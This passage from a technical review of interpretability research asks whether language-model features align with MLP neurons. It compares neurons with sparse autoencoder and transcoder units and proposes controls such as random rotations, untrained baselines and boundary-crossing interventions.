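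The disentangling measure failed more seriously. Scores could fall as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin also found, using artificial data with known features, that SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score lower when the measure removed many units at once. He recommends that researchers stop using it. SAEs have their largest lead over neurons on this measure, which Ye and colleagues had themselves found unstable.

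Another weakness of description scores is that a random layer already gets 0.66 to 0.68. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes the more general claim in its title.

Human ratings could help, but there are few of them. One member of Ye's team rated 50 units of each kind from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The rater saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, but didn't know which method the unit came from.

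| Units | Word or punctuation pattern | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, all activations | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten largest per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE units | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder units | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons did about as well as SAE units, but neither did well. About two thirds of the neurons had no pattern that the rater could recognise, so matching an SAE seems to be a low standard. The transcoder's lead over neurons with all their activations is larger than chance would usually produce, and it comes mostly from simple patterns. The comparison used one rater and one layer, so it can't support much more than this.

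### Transcoder units that copy neurons

In a preprint, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether the units that transcoders learn are really different from neurons. They treated each gated neuron as two candidate features, one for positive and one for negative activations, using the reading directions derived earlier. They compared these features with the units of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

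A transcoder unit is a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Chance cannot explain matches this close. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, with few units between them and the rest.

The table gives their results for one transcoder per model in the Gemma 3 family. The second and third columns are for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two columns each show an average over half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

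| Model | Neuron features as share of units | Share of unit activations | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of activations, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other units. Their share of activations rises steadily with model size at the single layer but not when averaged over the second half, so the trend may depend on the choice of layer and threshold.

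Neuron features are less common in the first half of these models. The same is true of the Llama 3.1 8B transcoder, where their share rose from 24 per cent in the first half to 34 per cent in the second, but in Qwen 3 1.7B it fell from 26 to 14 per cent. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in early layers and, for all but one transcoder, at least 40 per cent in late layers. One explanation they offer is that early neurons are more polysemantic and so less useful for a transcoder to copy.

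The copies are not exact. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron was among the layer's 32 strongest, possibly because the feature leaves out contexts that belong to the neuron's other meanings. In the 27B model, about 97,000 transcoder units match neurons in a layer that has 21,504 of them, or 43,008 candidate features counting both signs. Many candidates must therefore match several units each. The transcoder may have divided these candidates into narrower features or duplicated them.

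Ye and colleagues had earlier reported far less overlap. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 3.2 per cent of transcoder units closely matched a neuron, and 66 per cent did not match any neuron even loosely. However, they counted units instead of activations, compared only writing directions, and required a similarity of 0.9 for a close match. A rater found a pattern in 23 of 50 closely matched neurons but only 9 of 50 unmatched ones, so neurons that closely match a transcoder unit seem easier to interpret than the others.

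### Why a transcoder would copy neurons

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a transcoder can reduce its error by copying a frequently active neuron, whether or not that neuron represents a concept.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second gated MLP, with the same design and size, to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The training did not reward sparse or interpretable neurons, yet 72.6 per cent of the original neurons had a close match in the copy. When the copy had a quarter as many neurons, the figure was 6.3 per cent.

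*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a similar result for a model in which only a limited number of neurons are active at a time. A transcoder recovered the neurons' writing directions better than an SAE did, with an average similarity to the closest unit that was 53 per cent higher. The SAE used only the layer's output, while the transcoder also used the input that produced it.

Neuron features therefore show that transcoders recover individual neurons in the layer, but not that those neurons represent concepts. Training a transcoder on an MLP with random weights would be a useful control. If many of its units also copied neurons, the copying would have little to do with whether the neurons represent concepts.

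The copies still weaken one argument for dictionaries, because a transcoder isn't needed to find a unit with a clear meaning if that unit is nearly identical to a neuron. For example, one transcoder for the layer of Llama 3.1 8B containing the neurons that add numbers has 87 units that write the sum, and 63 of them closely match neurons. Removing all 87 units lowered accuracy on additions from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, and removing the original 28 neurons lowered it to 23.6 per cent.

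The 24 looser matches must contribute something that shows only when the 63 close matches are gone, because removing only the close matches left accuracy at 75.2 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead regard the looser matches as artifacts of training, since removing them alone had no noticeable effect.

### Whether the other units are real

The preprint's larger claim is that we may learn little about the model from units which do not match a neuron. The first piece of evidence is a comparison of how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. For a given token, the Jacobian is the table of how much each output coordinate would change with each input coordinate. If a transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP, their Jacobians should be similar.

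In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.3. It stayed at about 0.3 when the researchers counted only neuron features, but fell to about 0.05 when they counted only the other units. In late layers, the strongest neurons themselves matched the full layer better than the transcoder did.

This measure does not favour neuron features by definition. Suppose four neurons are equally active and have perpendicular directions. A unit that copies one of them and a unit that mixes all four equally both have a similarity of 0.5 to the four neurons' combined Jacobian. The low score of the other units is therefore evidence that they compute something different from the MLP. But the Jacobian describes only small changes, and a similarity of 0.3 is low even for the transcoder as a whole.

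The second piece of evidence is whether units reappear when one trains a transcoder again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the units with a close match in the other run. In transcoders that keep the 64 strongest units on each token:

- With about 32,000 units, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of these were neuron features.
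- With about a million units, 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of these were neuron features.

More than 90 per cent of neuron features reappeared at both sizes. Making the dictionary 32 times as large only doubled the number of stable units. The final number is close to 20,480, which is the count of neurons in the layer if each is counted twice, once for each sign.

The result was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each unit has its own learned threshold. The Gemma transcoders in the table above are also of this type. Of about 262,000 units, 67,000 reappeared but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they cannot explain these units, which makes it hard to accept their summary that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

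Part of the instability comes from how the transcoders were set up. In those that keep the 64 strongest units, the reading directions of non-neuron units often stayed close to their random starting values, with a typical similarity of 0.48. Those values differ between runs, so units that stay near them can't reappear in another run. A unit that fails to reappear may therefore reflect incomplete training rather than a lack of structure in the model. In the JumpReLU run that the researchers checked, however, most active units moved far from their starting values.

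The number of units that resemble neurons also depends on the starting point. When the researchers started each unit's reading direction at that of a neuron, 92 per cent of units ended with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 per cent from a random start. Training also reached the same error faster, so neuron directions are evidently a good place to start. But the high share of matches is not evidence about the model, because those units started at neuron directions.

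### Replacing the layer

If the strongest neurons carry most of the information a model needs, the model should still work when it uses only those. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on this test. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result. They kept the strongest neuron activations on each token, set the others to zero and applied the usual down-projection. In Gemma 3 4B, this gave a larger error in the layer's output than always predicting the average output would have.

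Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained linear map after the down-projection. Across the models they tested, next-token predictions were closer to the original model's with this correction than with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

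However, the comparison is uneven because the researchers applied a linear correction to the neurons but not to the transcoders. For Gemma 3 4B, this linear map has about 6.6 million weights per layer, and the researchers trained it partly to match the original model's predictions. The result shows that a small number of neurons carries enough information to restore the predictions, but a fair comparison would train both methods with the same goal. The correction also means that the neuron-based method, like the transcoders, needs extra training.

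Results were also mixed in circuit tracing. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the computation than the same number of neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of units active did not. Arora and colleagues, whose neuron circuits prompted much of this work, argue that every new dictionary method should be compared with neurons.

### Finding a chosen concept

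Shabalin and Piotrowski also used 113 classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment, programming language and toxic text. For each task, they chose the neuron and the transcoder unit that best separated the two classes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron was better on 79 tasks and the transcoder unit on 15, with 19 ties. On average, the neurons scored 0.883 and the transcoder units 0.843, where 0.5 is chance. Neurons also did better in the other seven models, although there were more transcoder units to choose from.

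This is better evidence than the probing results of Ye and colleagues, because the 113 tasks were the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. But the neurons' scores come from their full activations, including the weak ones, and the earlier drop in probing scores suggests that these may account for part of the lead.

A good score also doesn't mean that a neuron represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this with 1,500 common word pairs, or bigrams, such as "social security". The task was to distinguish text containing the full pair from text containing only one of the words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron scored 0.891 on average and the best transcoder unit scored 0.988.

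They then looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. It contained the right bigram for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder units and for none of the neurons. The bigrams did affect the neurons' activations, but only as one weak influence among others. Eight neurons together did much better, scoring 0.991, close to the transcoder's 0.996. The layer therefore contains information about the bigrams, spread over several neurons.

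The 75.6 per cent figure comes from one transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, neurons reached 0.6 per cent, one transcoder reached 21.7 per cent and another only 2.6 per cent, although both transcoders separated the classes about equally well. Whether a dictionary gives bigrams their own units evidently depends on how the dictionary is trained.

In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent. This result fits the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that such models have less superposition, but it comes from a single model.

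### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how coherent the units are by showing a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asking which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when all excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

A neuron that responded to both French text and recipes could pass the test, because the ten excerpts would probably include both. Equal scores at the top therefore do not show that the neurons are monosemantic, and the researchers ran no systematic human evaluation that could settle whether they are.

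Weak activations are a problem for dictionaries as well. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the most interpretable SAE units stayed coherent over their whole activation range, while the others became much less coherent at weaker activations. The problem seems to be worse for neurons, which fits the SoLU experiments.

A small example from Shabalin and Piotrowski shows what a dictionary can add. They prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three active neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to various colours, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". All three respond to "red", but none responds only to it.

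A transcoder had units that responded only to the word "red", and the researchers approximated each unit's writing direction with four neurons. For one unit, the best single neuron had a similarity of 0.73 to that direction, and the four together reached 0.85. The evidence comes from only one prompt, and the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had no such unit in its circuit, only units that resembled the three neurons. But if the example is typical, a dictionary is most useful where a few polysemantic neurons have to be read together.

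## What tests would decide the question

A neuron can score almost as well as a dictionary unit even if many other directions in the same activations score just as well. A test of alignment therefore has to compare neurons with arbitrary directions. The claims about separation and intervals need their own controls.

### Rotating the neuron axes

One test is to multiply a layer's activations h by a random rotation Q and compare how interpretable the coordinates are before and after. Each coordinate of Qh is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. The rotation loses no information, since its inverse recovers h exactly. The coordinates of Qh should be much harder to interpret than those of h if features align with neurons, and about as easy if features lie in arbitrary directions.

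This control comes from research on image classifiers. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many visual concepts had a matching unit in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. After a random rotation, the count fell by 80 per cent. Earlier work had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in two versions of AlexNet, one trained on images of places and one on the ImageNet collection.

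The drop in the number of interpretable units after rotation seems to depend on the nonlinearity. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), rotation caused no drop in two newer image networks at points with no activation function. At the residual output, the number stayed the same in one network and rose in the other. This fits the argument that a nonlinearity privileges the axes it acts on.

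Several rotation experiments on language models have measured whether separately trained models develop the same units, which is a different question. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared the 98,304 neurons of one GPT-2 medium model with those of four others. For each neuron, the researchers found the most strongly correlated neuron in each other model, then repeated the search among approximately rotated axes. Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, had an average correlation with their real matches that was more than 0.5 higher than with their rotated ones. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the low figure does not refute alignment, because the neurons in two models could represent different features. A neuron could also recur in every model and still be polysemantic.

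*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same baseline at successive stages of training. It also compared the effect of removing recurring neurons with that of removing other neurons, which is useful because recurrence alone does not show that a neuron matters.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes through training. Before training, the models matched each other only 0.003 better along their own axes than along rotated axes, a difference that chance could explain. This advantage grew most after about 60 billion tokens of text and was still growing when training ended. Tests on briefly trained models might therefore underestimate the advantage that develops with longer training.

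The LessWrong post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* comes closer to the test needed for alignment. It applied OpenAI's description procedure to 40 to 150 units each from learned dictionaries, random directions and neurons. The learned dictionaries did best, but the important comparison for alignment is between the neurons and the random directions.

### Making the comparison fair

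Rotation makes sparse activations dense. If 50 neurons are active on a token, nearly every rotated axis will be slightly active, so a measure that scores inactive units higher will automatically favour neurons. One remedy is to keep only the strongest activations on each token, and the same number of them for each set of units being compared. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per token and treating positive and negative activations as separate units when comparing neurons with dictionaries. The rotated axes need the same treatment, and the SAE should have as many units as the layer has neurons, counting each sign separately if necessary.

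A few high-variance neurons can also distort the baseline. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 14,335 have standard deviations of 0.1. After a rotation, that neuron accounts for about 41 per cent of the variance along the rotated axes on average, so many of the axes will resemble it. Rescaling the neurons to equal variance before the rotation avoids this problem.

Researchers should repeat the whole comparison in an untrained model, because a nonlinearity acts on the neuron axes even when the weights are random. They also need several rotations and several scoring runs. In Chanin's audit, two single scores were reliably different only if they differed by at least about 3.9 times the standard deviation between repeated runs.

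In an invented example, description scores average 0.74 for a layer's neurons and 0.80 for the units of an SAE with equal width and sparsity. The neurons look nearly as interpretable as the SAE units. The table adds three possible results for the controls this comparison lacks.

| Invented case | Neurons | Rotated axes | SAE units | Untrained neurons | Untrained rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
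| A | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

In case A, neurons score barely higher than arbitrary directions, so their high score is weak evidence of alignment. In case B, neurons beat the rotated axes by 0.18, three quarters of the SAE's lead over the same baseline. Untrained neurons lead by only 0.01, so training must have produced most of the advantage. In case C, untrained neurons already lead by 0.17, so the nonlinearity alone could explain nearly all of the advantage, and the result would be poor evidence that training aligned features with neurons.

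### Where a concept becomes concentrated

To test separation, researchers can count how many units a concept needs at each stage of an MLP layer. They would train probes on the input x, the readings before the nonlinearity, the activations h and the output m. Each probe could use 1, 2, 4 or more units. The count is the smallest number of units with which a probe comes close to the accuracy of an unrestricted probe at the same stage. In a gated MLP such as Llama 3.1 8B's, the readings before the nonlinearity are the 28,672 numbers in Gx and Ux together.

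Suppose the concept is plural nouns. If the layer separates it into one neuron, the count might be 200 in x, 1 in h and 200 in m, and the unrestricted probe would be more accurate on h than on x. If the count is already 1 before the nonlinearity, a reading direction matches the concept and the nonlinearity may add little. If the unrestricted probe improves but the count in h is still in the hundreds, the layer has separated the concept without aligning it with a single neuron.

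The search in h has an advantage because h has 3.5 times as many coordinates as x. Projecting x onto 14,336 random directions would give the probe as many coordinates to choose from without adding information. As explained earlier, researchers also need a layer with random weights as a control.

Kearney's measurements of GPT-2 are a partial precedent. The best direction he tried for detecting repeated tokens was 69 per cent accurate just before the first MLP layer and 92 per cent accurate just after it. For the MLP in layer 6, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. The first layer may therefore have made repetition easier to read, while the later one did not. But the earlier caveat about his fixed sets of directions also applies, and he did not probe h.

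A concept that needs two neurons is not necessarily evidence against alignment. As Chanin points out, a model might represent the letter L with separate features for upper and lower case. Each feature could have its own neuron, but a probe for "the letter L" would need both neurons.

### Testing intervals on new text

An interval is useful only if it predicts what new text contains. A test could work as follows:

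1. Fit the interval and name its concept on one sample of text, then fix both.
2. Run the model on ordinary text from several sources and randomly sample tokens whose activations fall in the interval.
3. Have raters judge whether the concept is present without knowing the activations. Report what share of the hits are correct, and what share of the concept's occurrences the interval catches.
4. Repeat the test with neighbouring intervals, intervals along random directions, and random intervals on the same neuron that contain equally many tokens.

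The text needs to contain concepts at their natural frequencies because, as the earlier overlap calculation showed, an interval that works on a balanced dataset can produce mostly false hits on ordinary text. If about 80 per cent of hits are correct, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 hits. Collecting that many for an interval that contains one token in 10,000 would take about 2.5 million tokens of text.

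The interval should also identify a feature better than a simple threshold does. If "above 3" identifies French as well as "between 3 and 5", the upper boundary is unnecessary.

Position in a line of text would make a good test case, because researchers can measure it exactly. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight transcoder units that were most active at particular character positions. Seven of them followed the response curve of a single neuron. If such a neuron peaked at position 40, half its maximum activation might correspond to either position 30 or position 50. A range of activations around that value would then include two separate ranges of positions, even though the neuron tracked position reliably.

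Tests should also compare intervals with the directions that Avrahamy and colleagues extract from a neuron's weights. Two texts can produce the same activation for different reasons, and these directions might distinguish them when the interval cannot. The extraction method found the same directions from different starting points. An equivalent check for intervals would be to fit them on two separate samples and compare their boundaries.

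### Testing whether the model uses the boundary

Suppose a neuron's activation is between 1 and 3 on recipes and between 3 and 5 on French text. Researchers could raise it from 3.2 to 4.8, which stays within the French interval, or from 2.8 to 3.2, which crosses the boundary. If later layers respond in proportion to the activation, the first change will have four times the effect of the second. If later layers process the intervals as different concepts, the second should have the larger effect. Testing many starting points would also reveal gradual boundaries.

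This comparison is more informative than setting the activation to zero, because zero may fall in another concept's interval. Haider and colleagues tried alternatives to zeroing, including replacing activations with an average. Perplexity rose by less than 0.7 when they did this only within intervals, and by 7.4 to 8.8 when they did it to whole neurons. But the interval method again changes fewer activations.

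The change should also affect only the intended part of the output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduces a measure of this for grammatical properties. An intervention on tense succeeds if it changes the predicted word from "makes" to "made", but not if it changes the word to "prepared". For concepts such as French, researchers could similarly check that the language changes while the meaning stays the same.

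### Misleading examples

Even a consistent set of strongly activating examples can give the wrong idea of what a neuron represents. Researchers studying BERT found an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seems to encode one simple concept but encodes something far more complex. Weighted sums of neurons can produce the same illusion. The researchers traced it to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections.

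A neuron might respond to both chess and military history. The passages that activate it most strongly could all be about chess in a collection of sports reports, and all about battles in a collection of history books. A rater who saw only one collection would confidently give an incomplete description. Researchers should therefore write the description using one collection and test it on others, including new sentences like those Huang and colleagues generated.

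The illusion could also bias the rotation test. Rotated axes are weighted sums of neurons, which the illusion also affects, so narrow text might make these axes look meaningful too. The measured gap between neurons and rotated axes would then be too small, and a layer whose features align with its neurons could appear to fail the test.

### Neurons that predict a concept without affecting the output

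Antverg and Belinkov found two problems with using probes to select neurons. They studied grammatical properties, mainly in multilingual BERT. Their neurons were the 768 coordinates of a layer's hidden state, but both problems could also arise with MLP neurons.

First, a probe's accuracy depends on the type of probe as well as on the neurons it receives. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings and two types of probe across 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best-ranked neurons, partly because one type of probe tended to memorise each word's label. Comparisons between neurons and SAE units should therefore use the same probes for both and check whether the probes can also learn random labels.

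Second, predicting a feature accurately from neurons does not show that the model uses them. The ranking method that usually worked best for probes with few neurons was worse at finding neurons that changed the model's output. For Spanish singular and plural in layer 12, changing the 140 coordinates it ranked highest produced the intended kind of error in 16 per cent of predictions. Changing 80 coordinates chosen by a simpler method, which ranks them by differences between average activations, produced that error in 40 per cent.

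The method of intervention mattered as well. For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting 50 coordinates to zero produced errors in only 1 per cent of predictions, and none of these were the intended error, in which only the gender is wrong. Shifting the same coordinates towards their averages for the other gender raised the error rate to 49 per cent, including 37 per cent with the intended error. But the shifts were as large as eight times the difference between the averages, so although these coordinates can influence gender, the model may not normally rely on them as much.

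Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that an intervention can change behaviour without locating the feature responsible. Suppose neuron C is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore C. Neuron D is always 0, but later layers would change the answer if it became active. A direction that combines C and D equally appears to track the concept because C varies with it.

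Copying the value along this direction from a text with the concept to one without it adds 1 to both neurons, so C becomes 0 and D becomes 1. The answer changes because of D, although D normally carries no information about the concept. Changing C alone would have had no effect. This risk applies particularly to rotated axes, SAE units and groups of neurons, because they all combine several neurons. Researchers should therefore also change the neurons separately and check that the altered activations resemble those on real text.

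### Interpreting mixed results

Researchers should report results by layer, since averaging over the whole model could hide a strong effect in late layers. They should also score units on samples from the full range of activation, and measure how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations.

Tests of a group of neurons should compare it with a group of the same number of randomly rotated axes. Suppose a feature's direction lies entirely within 28 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 being the number that Feucht and colleagues found for addition. After a random rotation, the 28 axes closest to that direction would contain only about 2 per cent of its squared length. The circuit of roughly 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues used to control subject-verb agreement would therefore be strong evidence that the information is concentrated in a small group of neurons if it clearly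 outperformed circuits of 100 rotated axes.

Since shared codes can also produce small circuits, researchers have to test single neurons too. They could check their tests on artificial data, as Chanin did for SAE measures using data with 16,384 known features. One artificial layer could give features their own neurons, another could spread each feature over 30 neurons, and a third could place features in random directions. A good set of tests should tell these three layers apart.

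The conclusions in the table apply only to the layers and concepts that researchers test.

| Pattern of results | Claim supported | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained neurons clearly beat rotated axes and match SAE units across their full activation range, with no such lead in untrained models | Training aligns features with neurons | Neurons are no easier to interpret than arbitrary directions |
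| Neurons score like rotated axes, and SAE units score higher | Features lie along other directions | Alignment |
| Neurons, rotated axes and SAE units all score alike | None, since the measure may not distinguish them | None |
| A concept is easier to recover from h than from x, beyond the gain in a random layer, but needs hundreds of neurons | Separation | Alignment |
| A concept is no easier to recover from h than from x with any number of units | None | Separation |
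| Neighbouring intervals predict different concepts better than all controls, and the output changes mainly at their boundary | The model uses intervals | One concept per neuron |
| Intervals predict new text, but the output changes in proportion to the activation | Intervals are useful descriptions | The model treats the intervals as separate concepts |
| Neurons beat rotated axes in late layers only | Alignment in late layers | Alignment throughout the model |
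| Neurons match SAE units at their strongest activations only | Strong activations are readable | One concept across a neuron's full range |
| Groups of a few dozen neurons beat equally large groups of rotated axes, but single neurons identify no feature | Partial alignment | One feature per neuron, and codes spread over most of the layer |
| Neurons predict a concept, but realistic changes to them have no specific effect on the output | The neurons carry information about the concept | The model relies on those neurons for the concept |
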